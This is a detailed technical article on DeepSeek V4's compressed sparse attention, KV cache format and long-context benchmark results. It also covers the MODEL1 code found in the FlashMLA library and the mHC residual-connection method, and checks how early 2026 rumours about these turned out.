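$$C_i = \sum_{j \in \text{block } i} S^a_j \odot C^a_j \;+ \sum_{j \in \text{block } i-1} S^b_j \odot C^b_j$$

Block *i* is a group of four consecutive tokens, *C* with the index *i* is the merged entry for that block, and *j* indexes the tokens in a block. The model computes two lists of 512 numbers for each token, *C* with the superscript *a* and *C* with the superscript *b*. It uses the *a* list to merge the token's own block and the *b* list to help merge the next one. The two kinds of *S* are the weights for these lists, and the circled dot means multiplying two lists number by number.

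Each entry therefore draws on eight tokens, four from its own block and four from the previous one, but there is still only one entry per four tokens. The overlap presumably helps when a name or expression spans two blocks.

The weights come from a further formula:

$$[S^a; S^b] = \mathrm{softmax}([Z^a + B^a;\; Z^b + B^b])$$

*Z* is a list of scores that the model computes from each token, and *B* is a learned adjustment for the token's place in its block. The semicolons show that the model joins the values for the two blocks. Softmax turns these values into positive weights that add up to one across the eight tokens, separately for each of the 512 numbers.

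For example, suppose the previous block gets practically no weight for one of those numbers. If the four tokens of the current block have the values 2, 10, 4 and 0 and the weights 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, the merged number is 7.6, whereas a simple average would be 4. A different token may get most of the weight for another of the 512 numbers, so the entry can preserve some information from each token, but not all of it, because one list of numbers has replaced four.

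After merging the tokens, a CSA layer selects entries much as V3.2 selects tokens. The scoring formula is the same, except that *s* is now a merged entry and *k* is a key merged in the same way. V4-Pro's indexer has 64 heads and selects the 1,024 best entries, while V4-Flash's selects 512. Since each entry stands for four tokens, V4-Pro's selection covers about 4,096 tokens, twice as many as V3.2's, although in less detail.

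V4's other layers use Heavily Compressed Attention, or HCA, which merges every 128 tokens, about 13 lines of code, into one entry. The formula is simpler because the blocks do not overlap:

$$C_i = \sum_{j \in \text{block } i} S_j \odot C_j$$

The symbols mean the same as before, but a block now has 128 tokens, each token has only one list of numbers, and the weights across the block add up to one. So few entries remain that the layer reads all of them without an indexer.

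CSA and HCA layers also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent tokens are usually the most relevant and a layer can only read merged entries from earlier blocks, not the block the model is still writing. Without the uncompressed tokens, the HCA layers of a model writing the 100th token of a 128-token block could not read the previous 99 tokens.

V4-Pro has 61 layers. The first two use HCA, and the rest alternate between CSA and HCA. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* describes the same pattern in the configuration file that DeepSeek published with the weights, where the numbers 128 and 4 alternate. V4-Flash's first two layers read only recent tokens. Of its other 41 layers, 21 use CSA and 20 use HCA, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026).

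The two types seem to complement each other. Suppose V4 is writing a call to a function whose definition is 700,000 tokens back. An HCA layer reads an entry that blends the definition with the dozen lines around it. This may be enough to detect something relevant there, but probably not to reproduce the argument names. A CSA layer can retrieve more detail if its indexer ranks the right entries in the top 1,024. If it misses them, a later CSA layer searches again.

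### A million tokens in V4-Pro

The table gives the number of entries that one layer handles when the model writes a new token at the end of a million-token text. The figures for V3.2 are hypothetical, since DeepSeek did not train it on texts that long.

| | V3.2 | V4-Pro, CSA layer | V4-Pro, HCA layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the cache | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | about 7,800 |
| Entries the indexer scores | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | none |
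| Entries attention reads | 2,048 | 1,024 | about 7,800 |
| Recent tokens it also reads uncompressed | none | 128 | 128 |

DeepSeek estimates that at this length V4-Pro needs 27 percent of V3.2's computation per token and 10 percent of its KV cache. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10 and 7 percent.

By a rough count, most of the reduction in computation seems to come from the search. Each of the indexer's 64 heads compares 128 numbers, so scoring one entry takes 8,192 multiplications. If V3.2's indexer is the same size, its 61 layers would need about 500 billion multiplications to search a million tokens for each new token. V3.2's 37 billion active parameters account for about one multiplication each per token, so the search would take more than ten times as many. V4-Pro searches in only about 30 layers, with a quarter as many entries in each, so it needs about 61 billion. It also uses less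 precise numbers for the search, so each multiplication takes less computation.

This saving is much larger than the extra computation required by V4-Pro's additional active parameters. But with a short prompt there is little to search, and V4-Pro probably needs more computation per token than V3.2 because it is larger.

The cache is smaller mostly because of the merging. V4-Pro stores an average of about 127,000 entries per layer across its CSA and HCA layers for a million tokens, or 13 percent as many as V3.2. The rest of the reduction presumably comes from storing each entry more compactly. V4's cache is about 2 percent of the size it would be under a common attention design with none of DeepSeek's compression.

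A server could therefore hold about ten conversations of a million tokens each in the memory that V3.2 would need for one. At the April launch, DeepSeek made a million tokens the default context length in all its official services. Its servers also save the merged entries on disk and reload them when a new prompt begins with the same text. If a programmer asks ten questions about the same codebase and puts the code at the beginning of each prompt, V4 has to process most of it only once.

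DeepSeek soon changed the design again. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on the model it released in September, describes a 40-layer network in which all but two layers use a successor called Compressed Sparse Attention 2. The new model also has a "hierarchical" indexer, which suggests that searching all the merged entries still took more computation than DeepSeek wanted.

### Finding information in a million tokens

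DeepSeek tested the V4 preview on very long texts with two benchmarks. In MRCR, which OpenAI created, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests. For example, the user may have asked for eight poems about the sea, and the model has to reproduce the sixth. The score measures how closely the copy matches the original. In CorpusQA, the model answers questions about a large collection of documents, which DeepSeek considers closer to real use than MRCR.

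| Test | V4-Pro | V4-Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, up to a million tokens | 83.5 | 78.7 | 92.9 | 76.3 |
| CorpusQA, up to a million tokens | 62.0 | 60.5 | 71.7 | 53.8 |

V4-Pro beat Gemini by seven or eight points on each test and trailed Claude by nine or ten. DeepSeek ran all these models itself to keep the conditions the same. It left out GPT-5.4 because OpenAI's service failed to respond to many of the queries.

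V4-Flash also beat Gemini on both tests, and on CorpusQA it was 1.5 points behind V4-Pro, which has more than five times as many parameters. Model size therefore seems to matter less here than the attention mechanism and training.

V4-Pro scores 83.5 on MRCR overall, but its accuracy falls as conversations get longer. DeepSeek reports that retrieval is very stable up to 128,000 tokens and gets visibly worse after that. According to Hugging Face's article, V4-Pro stays above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens on the version with eight hidden requests, but scores 0.59 at a million. The overall score must therefore include shorter conversations or easier versions of the task, so it would be wrong to read it as V4-Pro's accuracy with a full million tokens.

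V4's attention design may contribute to the decline. With 128,000 tokens, a CSA layer in V4-Pro reads one in 31 of its merged entries, and with a million tokens only one in 244, so the indexer has many more chances to pick the wrong ones. But a longer conversation also contains more text that resembles the answer, which would make the task harder for any model. Separating the two effects would require comparing V4 with an otherwise identical model that reads everything, and DeepSeek published no such comparison.

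V4 also depends heavily on written-out reasoning in these tests. Without it, V4-Pro's score falls to 44.7 on MRCR and 35.6 on CorpusQA. One likely reason is that every token the model writes triggers a new search, so a model that reasons at length has many more chances to find the relevant text. The reasoning takes up space in the context too, and Hugging Face's article recommends a context of at least 384,000 tokens for V4's highest reasoning setting. A programmer who fills 900,000 tokens with code leaves only 100,000 for the reasoning and the answer.

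### Large codebases

Copying a poem from a long conversation is different from repairing a large program. To change a date format, for instance, a model may have to find the function that produces the date, all the code that relies on the old format, and the tests that need updating. Nobody tells it how many such places there are, and missing one can break the program.

DeepSeek's tests of V4 as a coding agent involve this kind of work, but they provide little evidence of how it handles very long prompts. The company capped the context at 512,000 tokens, about half of what V4 accepts. The agent also opens files as it needs them, so it can repair a large repository while reading only a small part of it. PortBench, CAISI's private test, also provides little evidence, because the agent does not have to read the program it is rewriting as one long prompt.

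*Code-QA-Bench* (2026), an independent benchmark, asks questions about repositories with their documentation removed, so models have to work out the answers from the code. V4-Pro scored 0.892 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.891. That is impressive for V4, especially since Opus might have had an advantage from having generated the questions. But the models again explored each repository with tools, in up to 60 steps, and the paper lists V4-Pro with a context of only 128,000 tokens.

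It is also not quite certain which model was tested. The paper identifies it as "deepseek-v4-0324", while DeepSeek calls it "deepseek-v4-pro". If "0324" is a date, it falls a month before the preview came out.

The website AI Productivity describes a test that comes closer to the January claim. A developer gave V4 three real codebases of 45,000, 180,000 and 520,000 tokens and asked it to trace dependencies, make changes across several files and isolate bugs. With the smallest codebase, V4 correctly followed function calls through eight files. The website rates the results as solid below about 150,000 tokens and says the test begins to strain the model's limits at 180,000.

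That is close to the length at which DeepSeek's own retrieval scores begin to fall. But with only three codebases, the agreement could easily be a coincidence, since a codebase may be difficult because of its structure rather than its length. A better test would surround the same bugs with increasing amounts of unrelated code, so that only the length changed.

### Whether the January claim was right

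There is good evidence that V4 handles long prompts better than DeepSeek's earlier models. Besides accepting about eight times as much text, V4 scores higher on LongBench-V2, a multiple-choice test about long texts that includes some questions on code repositories. In DeepSeek's tests of the models before post-training, V3.2 scored 40.2 percent, V4-Flash 44.7 and V4-Pro 51.5.

V4-Flash has less than half as many parameters as V3.2, so greater size cannot explain its improvement. Better training data may have helped as much as the new attention. DeepSeek collected more long documents for V4 but prioritized scientific papers and technical reports, so it is unclear whether V4 improved as much with long code as with long texts in general.

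An insider in January could have known about this progress more reliably than about V4's lead over Claude and GPT. Coding scores can change a lot in the last months of training, but DeepSeek had to settle the main features of V4's attention much earlier. During the long first stage of training, DeepSeek increased the length of the texts from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, 64,000 and then a million, and it used sparse attention from the 64,000-token step onwards. DeepSeek's chatbot already had the million-token limit by mid-February.

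Techzine correctly guessed in January that V4's handling of long prompts built on the sparse attention of V3.2-Exp. Its guess did not include token merging, which accounts for most of the reduction in cache size and a good part of the reduction in searching.

The official V4-Pro, released in August, keeps the preview's structure. SemiAnalysis lists new scores for it on agent work, software and academic questions, but none on retrieval from very long texts. The preview's results are therefore still the main evidence on how well V4 uses a million tokens.

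Those results offer little support for some outlets' merged version of the claim, that V4 beat Claude and GPT specifically on very long coding prompts. V4-Pro lost to Opus 4.6 on both long-text benchmarks, neither of which tests programming. DeepSeek has no scores on them for GPT or for Opus 4.5, the best Claude model in January. V4 may have been ahead of Opus 4.5 on long prompts, but DeepSeek has published no result showing this.

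## The MODEL1 identifiers in DeepSeek's public code

On about 20 January 2026, a week and a half after the January report, programmers noticed an unfamiliar name, MODEL1, in FlashMLA, DeepSeek's public library of GPU code for attention. The code was better evidence than the rumours because DeepSeek had written it and anyone could read it. It showed how an unannounced model stores and reads its KV cache, and the details closely match V4. But it did not clearly show that V4 merges several tokens into one cache entry, the main reason V4's cache is so small.

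### What FlashMLA does

A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU and performs one part of a model's calculation. FlashMLA's kernels perform multi-head latent attention, the memory-saving form of attention that DeepSeek has used since V2. These kernels combine several steps of attention, from reading the KV cache to adding up the weighted values. Ordinary mathematical software could do the steps one at a time, but moving the intermediate results in and out of the GPU's main memory would be slow.

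A fast kernel works only with one exact arrangement of bytes. V3.2 uses 656 bytes for each cache entry. If its kernel were used for a model with 584-byte entries, it would start reading the second entry 72 bytes too late, and the output would be nonsense. A model with a new cache layout therefore needs new kernels before it can run at full speed, even in private tests.

vLLM and SGLang, two programs from other developers for running language models on servers, also use FlashMLA for V4, and both supported the model from its first day. In LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026), the SGLang team thanked DeepSeek for its "Day-0 collaboration". DeepSeek could have shared the new kernels privately, so outside use of the library does not explain why MODEL1 appeared in public three months before V4. Perhaps it was easier to maintain one version of the library than a public one and a secret one. The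 placeholder suggests that somebody at least wanted to keep the product's name out of the code.

### The January update

TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly prepares new flagship AI model ahead of Lunar New Year* (2026) reported that MODEL1 appeared alongside V32, DeepSeek's label for V3.2. Developers had found that the two differed in KV cache layout, sparse attention and the handling of FP8, a format that stores each number in one byte.

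Gülen reported 28 mentions of MODEL1 across 114 files, and AI CERTs gave a range of 28 to 31 mentions. Twenty-eight mentions can appear in at most 28 files, so 114 is presumably the total number of files in the update or in the library.

According to AI-Radar's *DeepSeek working on a new model?*, the name MODEL1 appeared in the file that other programs use to call the library. PaperAgent's *Inside DeepSeek’s FlashMLA Update* found that DeepSeek later changed that file, removing the wording "MODEL1-specific" but keeping the settings it referred to. Copies of the library that are still online are consistent with this account, since their version of the file mentions only V3, V3.1 and V3.2, while MODEL1 remains in the files that implement the library's functions.

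Code in one of those files counts the numbers in each key. It treats the model as V32 if there are 576 and as MODEL1 if there are 512, and any other count produces an error. MODEL1 is therefore the label of a cache format, which several models could share.

### Keys and values of 512 numbers

V3.2 stores 576 numbers in each cache entry. Of these, 512 hold the token's compressed content, which serves as the whole value and as part of the key. The other 64 encode the token's position and belong only to the key. In MODEL1, the key and the value each have 512 numbers.

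V4 has the same arrangement. *DeepSeek V4* describes entries of 512 numbers, with position encoded in the last 64 and the other 448 used for everything else. The whole entry serves as both key and value, so V4's values also contain position information.

This creates a problem that V3.2 did not have. DeepSeek's models encode a token's position by treating the 64 numbers as pairs and rotating each pair by an angle that grows with the position. Suppose the angle is one degree per token. The query of token 110 turns by 110 degrees and the key of token 100 by 100 degrees, so they are 10 degrees apart. For tokens 1,110 and 1,100 the difference is also 10 degrees, so attention depends on the distance between two tokens and not on where they are in the text. But if the values turn as well, the model gets a value turned by 100 degrees in the first case and by 1,100 degrees in the second. Attention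 would then produce different results for the same function call at the beginning and the end of a program.

V4 corrects this by turning the result back by the position of the current token. In the example, 100 − 110 and 1,100 − 1,110 both give −10 degrees. In general:

$$R_{-t}\sum_s a_{t,s}\,R_s\,c_s = \sum_s a_{t,s}\,R_{s-t}\,c_s$$

Here *t* is the position of the current token and *s* is the position of a stored entry. The part of the entry that encodes position is *c*, before rotation, and *a* is the weight that attention gives the entry. *R* is the rotation for the position in its subscript. On the right-hand side, the rotation depends only on the distance between *s* and *t*.

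In January, people correctly noticed that something about the values was new. Data Party THU, in *What DeepSeek's Secret "Model1" Reveals About the Upcoming V4 LLM*, called it "Value Vector Position Awareness" and described it as a way to keep information about position from fading in long texts. That explanation was probably wrong. In V4, position gets into the values because DeepSeek uses one list of numbers for two purposes, and the added mechanism removes an unwanted side effect of doing so.

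### The storage calculation

V4 stores the 64 position numbers in two bytes each, for accuracy, and the remaining 448 in one byte each, for a total of 128 + 448 = 576 bytes. V3.2 stores 64 numbers in two bytes each and 512 in one byte each, for a total of 128 + 512 = 640 bytes. So 576 is both the count of numbers in a V3.2 entry (64 + 512) and the count of bytes in a V4 entry.

These sums leave out the scale factors. The one-byte format cannot hold a number above 448 (by coincidence, also the count of one-byte numbers in a V4 entry), so the software splits the numbers into groups and stores a scale factor for each group. If the largest number in a group is 1,000, halving it gives 500, which is still too large, so the software divides the whole group by 4 and stores the 1,000 as 250. When the kernel reads the group, it multiplies the numbers by 4.

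V3.2 has four groups of 128 numbers and uses four bytes for each factor. MODEL1 has seven groups of 64, but its factors take only one byte each, because they are always powers of two and the software can store just the exponent. These are the totals in FlashMLA's code:

| Bytes per cache entry | V3.2 | MODEL1 |
|---|---|---|
| Position numbers, two bytes each | 128 | 128 |
| Other numbers, one byte each | 512 | 448 |
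| Subtotal | 640 | 576 |
| Scale factors | 16 | 7 |
| Unused | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 656 | 584 |

The code that vLLM uses for the released V4 has the same total, 584 bytes, made up of 448, 128 and 8. A chance match is very unlikely, because another model would need the same split of numbers, the same precision for each part and the same space for scale factors.

MODEL1's entry is 11 percent smaller than V3.2's. PaperAgent compared 576 bytes with 656, which makes the saving look slightly larger because only the second figure includes the scale factors. MODEL1's factors are easy to miss because they are stored at the end of a block of entries, rather than in the middle of each entry as in V3.2, so each entry appears to take up only 576 bytes.

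The library also rounds each MODEL1 block up to a multiple of 576 bytes, so a 64-entry block of 37,376 bytes gets 64 bytes of padding. This also matches V4's technical report, in which DeepSeek wrote that it had designed the cache layout and the sparse-attention kernel together, and gave block padding as an example.

DeepSeek's *A Deep Dive Into The Flash MLA FP8 Decoding Kernel on Hopper* (2025) calculates that a 128,000-token request would need 8.72 gibibytes if every number took two bytes. The same request needs about 5.0 gibibytes with the 656-byte format and would need about 4.4 with MODEL1's format.

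The new format alone would therefore cut V4's memory use by about a tenth. V4 also merges tokens, so V4-Pro needs only a tenth of V3.2's cache at a million tokens. vLLM estimates that even with two bytes for every number in both designs, a million tokens would take 9.62 gibibytes in V4 and 83.9 in a model built like V3.2. FlashMLA's code could not have made this saving clear, because a kernel reads a 584-byte entry the same way whether it represents one token or 128.

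### The second cache

Two optional settings give the kernel a second cache and a list of which entries to read from it. They were the closest thing to a clue about merging, but the library's documentation describes the cache's contents only as "extra tokens".

V4 needs two caches because each of its compressed layers reads the last 128 tokens in full as well as merged entries from further back. LMSYS explains that SGLang gives FlashMLA the recent tokens as the ordinary cache and the merged entries as the extra one, and that a single kernel handles both. In one of V4-Pro's sparse layers, 128 recent tokens and 1,024 merged entries share the same total attention weight, so using two separate kernels would require a further step to combine their results.

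The second cache is now the strongest link between MODEL1 and the structure of V4's attention, but in January its purpose was unclear. For example, it could have held a long document that many users were asking about, so that the server could share one copy among them. PaperAgent listed the second cache among the main changes without saying what it was for.

Copies of the library that use the name MODEL1 have two other features that fit V4. The copies are undated, so DeepSeek may have added these features after January. One is the attention sink, which V4 uses. Attention weights normally add up to one, so a layer has to give weight to some tokens even when none are relevant. The layer divides each token's strength by a total, and a sink adds a learned amount to that total, so the weights add up to less than one. If two tokens each have a strength of 1, each normally gets a weight of 0.5.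 With a sink of 2, each gets 0.25.

The other is a special kernel for MODEL1 on Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips, in a folder whose name includes "small topk". Top-k is the number of entries that sparse attention selects, and it is smaller in V4 than in V3.2.

The MODEL1 code accepts either 64 or 128 query heads, which are the parallel searches within a layer. V4-Flash has 64 and V4-Pro has 128, but nobody could have concluded from this that DeepSeek would release two models, because the code for V3.2 accepts both numbers too.

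### Blackwell support

Blackwell support did little to distinguish MODEL1 from V3.2. Before MODEL1 appeared, FlashMLA's documentation already listed sparse attention on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and on Hopper, the previous generation. Gülen reported that the update made MODEL1 compatible with both generations, and V4 does run on both. Gülen called the Blackwell chips "forthcoming", but the documentation already gave speeds measured on one of them, the B200.

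It was not evidence that DeepSeek had trained the new model on Blackwell chips either, because these kernels are for running a finished model. The library contains code for Nvidia's chips, so work to run V4 on Huawei's could have been far advanced without appearing in it.

### How the January readings turned out

| Reading | Who reported it | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODEL1 is a separate architecture | TechNode, Data Party THU | Right | V4's attention has a new structure as well as a new cache format |
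| It uses 512 numbers per key | Gülen, Data Party THU, PaperAgent | Right | V4 does too |
| It reads a second cache | PaperAgent | Right | V4 reads recent tokens and merged entries together |
| This is a "return" to 512 | Gülen, Data Party THU | Wrong | V3, V3.1 and V3.2 all used 576 |
| V3.2's 576 numbers are 128 for position and 448 for content | Data Party THU | Wrong | They are 64 and 512; MODEL1 has 128 and 448 bytes |
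| Attention to selected tokens is new | Data Party THU | Wrong | V3.2 already had it |
| MODEL1 may include Engram | Gülen, Data Party THU | Wrong for V4 | V4's architecture does not include it |
| DeepSeek chose 512 to suit Blackwell | Data Party THU | Undetermined | The technical report gives no reason for the number |
| DeepSeek timed the update for the anniversary of R1 | Press reports, according to AI CERTs | Undetermined | DeepSeek did not comment |

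Data Party THU asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to analyse the changes to the library. Gülen credited a very similar list of findings, including the unusual phrase about value vectors, to Reddit users. The same analysis probably circulated in several places, so the agreement between the two articles adds little support for their shared claims.

The guess about Engram had little to do with the code. Engram looks up stored vectors for short token sequences outside attention, and FlashMLA contains only attention code, so it would look much the same whether or not a model used Engram. Data Party THU took the name from online discussions and supposed, incorrectly, that Engram might be a way of compressing the KV cache. TechNode was more careful, and reported the findings from the code separately from developers' speculation that DeepSeek would use Engram and mHC, its method for widening the residual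 path. V4 uses mHC but not Engram. Because mHC also works outside attention, FlashMLA gave no more support to the guess about mHC than to the one about Engram.

### Whether MODEL1 was V4

DeepSeek had not commented on MODEL1 when Gülen wrote about it on 21 January, and it does not seem to have confirmed since then that MODEL1 was V4. The format is hardly in doubt, however, because V4's keys have 512 numbers, which the library's own test classifies as MODEL1. It is still uncertain which model DeepSeek's engineers were running in January, since V4-Pro and V4-Flash share the format and an earlier version that DeepSeek never released could have used it too.

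The conclusion was much less certain at the time. Data Party THU argued that MODEL1 had to be the next major version because the code treated it as an alternative to V32, not a modification of it. But V3.2-Exp had also needed new attention code, and DeepSeek had called that model experimental and changed only the decimal in its version number. MODEL1 could have been another such experiment, or the reasoning model R2. AI-Radar left open whether MODEL1 was based on an existing model or completely new.

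Nothing in the code indicated a release date. Gülen's article said that the discovery suggested a mid-February launch, but that date came from the January report. V4 appeared thirteen weeks after the discovery. DeepSeek's previous release did not help predict this interval, because the company had published its account of V3.2's new kernel on 29 September 2025, the same day it released V3.2-Exp.

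The code contained no information about the model's quality either. A kernel does the same calculation whatever the model's weights are, so it would run a model with random weights just as fast as a well-trained one. FlashMLA handles only attention, so programmers could not have learned from it how many experts or parameters the model had.

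## The mHC paper, whose method V4 used

The guess that DeepSeek's next model would use Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC) came from a research paper the company posted on 31 December 2025. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how to widen the residual connection, the path that carries a layer's input past the layer, without making training unstable. V4 uses the method and has the same main settings as the models in the paper.

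### Why people read the papers as previews

One reason was that DeepSeek revised the paper on 5 January, four days before the January report, according to the online timeline *DeepSeek V4 Overview & News*. This timing was weak evidence, because DeepSeek publishes papers all year and one was likely to appear shortly before any news of a new model.

Another was that Liang Wenfeng, who decides what DeepSeek builds, is the last of the paper's 20 authors. *梁文锋狙击战* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, counts 11 papers with his name over three years. His name on a paper therefore suggests that the project mattered to the company, but not that its results would be in the next model.

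DeepSeek's record was a better reason. Its mixture-of-experts design first appeared in the DeepSeekMoE paper, in a model that routed each token to 6 of 64 experts. According to Recode China AI, V2 expanded the pool to 160, and V3 later had 256. V3 and then V4 also used a method from a 2024 paper for spreading work evenly among the experts. The blog post *Revisit DeepSeek Key Papers* follows 13 papers from January 2024 to January 2026 and describes each as a building block for later work. Such a list makes the record look a little too good, since people who compile one afterwards tend to choose papers that influenced later work.

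In early January DeepSeek also expanded its year-old paper on R1 from 22 pages to 86. This was poor evidence that a successor was about to launch, though some readers inferred that one was close because DeepSeek would be unlikely to explain R1 in such detail if it still depended on keeping the method secret. DeepSeek had published R1's weights and the outline of its training on the day of R1's release, and much of the added detail had already appeared in a version published in *Nature* in September 2025.

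A better clue was in the mHC paper itself, where Xie and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek's "in-house large-scale training experiments" supported their results. They had also adapted the method to DualPipe, DeepSeek's schedule for dividing the training of a large model among many GPUs. That is a lot of work for a method that a company means to try only on small models. V4-Pro's training was probably under way by then, and engineers can't easily replace the residual path halfway through, so DeepSeek had most likely already chosen mHC for the model.

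### From one stream to four

With an ordinary residual connection, the original input reaches the end of a network of any depth, together with everything the layers have added. The drawback is that a single list of numbers has to carry all the information any later layer might need.

Researchers at ByteDance proposed a wider path in 2024, under the name Hyper-Connections. The model keeps several lists for each token, called streams, which start out identical and then diverge. At each step it updates them like this:

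$$X' = BX + C\,F(AX)$$

*X* holds the streams before the step, one in each row, and *X'* holds them afterwards. *F* is the layer's computation, either attention or the experts. *A* contains one weight per stream, which the model uses to combine the streams into a single input for the layer. *C* also contains one weight per stream, which sets how much of the layer's output goes into that stream. *B* is a square table of weights that mixes the streams with one another as they bypass the layer.

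Suppose there are two streams, each holding one number, 10 and 2. If *A* is 0.5 and 0.5, the layer receives 6. If the layer then outputs 1 and *C* is 1 and 0.5, the first stream gains 1 and the second gains 0.5. *B* mixes the original streams, combining nine tenths of each with one tenth of the other, which turns 10 and 2 into 9.2 and 2.8. Adding the gains makes the new streams 10.2 and 3.3.

The layer still receives one list of the usual width, so four streams need hardly any more computation than one. The weights vary from token to token because the model computes them from the current contents of the streams, then adds a fixed part that it learned in training. With four streams, it needs 24 weights for each token at each step: 4 for *A*, 16 for *B* and 4 for *C*.

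In a small test, Xie and colleagues switched on the three parts of Hyper-Connections one at a time. Learned mixing (*B*) alone reduced the model's prediction error, or loss, by 0.022, and adding learned weights for reading and writing brought the total reduction to only 0.027. *B* therefore accounted for most of the improvement in this test, but it was also the part that could make training unstable.

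### Why the mixing needs a constraint

A signal from an early layer passes through every later *B*, so the effects multiply. If each layer enlarges the signal by a factor of 1.1, it is about 335 times as large after V4-Pro's 61 layers. But each layer has two steps, one for attention and one for the experts, and if each step enlarges the signal by 1.1, the factor after 122 steps is about 112,000. If each step shrinks the signal instead, it soon disappears. Gradients, the corrections that training sends back through the network, pass through the same matrices in the opposite direction and can also grow or vanish.

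One cure would be to leave the streams unmixed, but then they could exchange information only through the layers. DeepSeek chose to allow mixing under three conditions:

$$B_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j B_{ij} = 1, \qquad \sum_i B_{ij} = 1$$

Here *i* is the row and *j* is the column. No weight may be negative, and each row and each column must add up to 1. The example matrix, with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), meets these conditions.

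The row condition makes each new stream a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can never produce a number larger than the largest it started with. The column condition means the model distributes all of each old stream, so the total stays the same. In the example, 9.2 and 2.8 add up to 12, as 10 and 2 did. The product of two matrices that meet these conditions also meets them, so the mixing cannot enlarge a signal even after 122 steps. The "manifold" in the method's name is the set of all matrices that meet these conditions.

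The model's raw values for *B* can be any numbers at all, so it has to convert them. It first applies the exponential function, which makes them positive. Then it divides each column by its sum, then each row by its sum, and repeats. This is the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, from 1967. If the raw values are 1.1, 0, 0 and 0, the exponential turns them into roughly 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the first round goes as follows:

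$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.5 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.33 & 0.67 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows now add up to 1, but correcting them has changed the column sums to 0.93 and 1.07. After a second round, the column sums are 0.995 and 1.005. With more rounds, the matrix approaches 0.634 and 0.366 in the first row and the reverse in the second. DeepSeek stops after 20 rounds.

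DeepSeek also limits the other weights, to between 0 and 1 in *A* and between 0 and 2 in *C*, so that positive and negative weights cannot cancel each other. But mHC does not limit what the layer *F* computes, which may be why V4 still had trouble in training. DeepSeek traced that trouble to extreme values in the expert layers.

### What the experiments found

Xie and colleagues trained models with 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using a design that was based on V3 and had four streams. They compared three versions of the largest model, one with an ordinary residual connection, one with free mixing, and one with mHC. They trained each version on 262 billion tokens.

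About 12,000 steps into the training of the 27-billion-parameter model, the loss of the version with free mixing suddenly rose. To find out why, the team multiplied its mixing matrices together and measured how much the product could enlarge a signal. The factor peaked at about 3,000. That is only about 14 percent per step over the model's 60 steps, so no single matrix had to enlarge the signal much. With mHC, the factor never went above about 1.6. It was not exactly 1 because 20 rounds leave the column sums slightly wrong.

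| Test (%) | Ordinary | Free mixing | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
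| TriviaQA (trivia) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

On average, mHC scored 4.5 points higher than the ordinary model. Free mixing scored 3.6 points higher despite its unstable training, so most of the benefit at this size came from having four streams. The constraint was a precaution for much larger models, where a sudden rise in the loss might ruin months of work. mHC's advantage over the ordinary model shrank only slightly between 3 and 27 billion parameters, which was encouraging, but V4-Pro is about 60 times as large as the largest model tested.

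None of the eight tests involves programming, so the paper was good evidence about V4's design but could not support the claim that V4 was strong at coding.

The main overhead comes from moving data. For each token at each step, an ordinary residual connection reads or writes three lists of numbers in the GPU's memory, while a simple version of Hyper-Connections with four streams reads or writes about 34. The team reduced this by combining several operations into single GPU programs. To save memory, they also discarded intermediate results during training and recomputed them when needed. With these changes, mHC with four streams made training take 6.7 percent longer, which would add almost a week to a 100-day run.

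### The method in V4 and V4.1-Flash

Both V4 models have four streams and use 20 rounds of normalization, as in the mHC paper. Each stream in V4-Pro holds 7,168 numbers per token, so the residual path carries 28,672. *DeepSeek V4* also gives 6.7 percent as the extra time, but measures it on one stage of the training schedule. It is hard to say how much mHC improved the model without a version of V4 trained on an ordinary residual connection.

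DeepSeek revised the method for V4.1-Flash in September. In V4 the GPU has to read all the streams to compute *A*, and then read them again to apply it. The revised form, Single-Pass mHC, uses the *A* that the model computed one step earlier:

$$X' = BX + C\,F(A_{\text{previous}}X)$$

Since these weights are ready in advance, the GPU can mix the layer's input and compute the next set of weights in a single read of the streams. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, with four streams this halves the memory traffic when the finished model runs, from the equivalent of 20 lists per token to 10. The weights are slightly out of date, but DeepSeek found that this barely affected quality.

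### Later tests and criticism

Within weeks, other researchers questioned the 20 rounds. *mHC-lite* (January 2026) points out that the normalization sometimes converges too slowly. If the values in the example were 1 and 1 in the first row and 0.0001 and 1 in the second, the column sums would still be about 2 percent off after 20 rounds, and such errors can build up over many layers. The paper's alternative uses an old theorem that every matrix meeting the three conditions is a weighted average of ways to reorder the streams. The matrix with 0.634 and 0.366, for instance, is 63.4 percent "leave the two streams alone" and 36.6 percent "swap them". A model can learn those percentages directly, without normalizing columns and rows. Four streams have only 24 possible orders, but eight have 40,320, so the method becomes impractical with many streams.

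*Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) presents another method that enforces the conditions exactly. In an image classification test, it did slightly better than mHC, even when mHC used 30 rounds. But the test used a small model of a different kind, and the factor of 1.6 that DeepSeek measured suggests that the errors did little harm in its 27-billion-parameter model.

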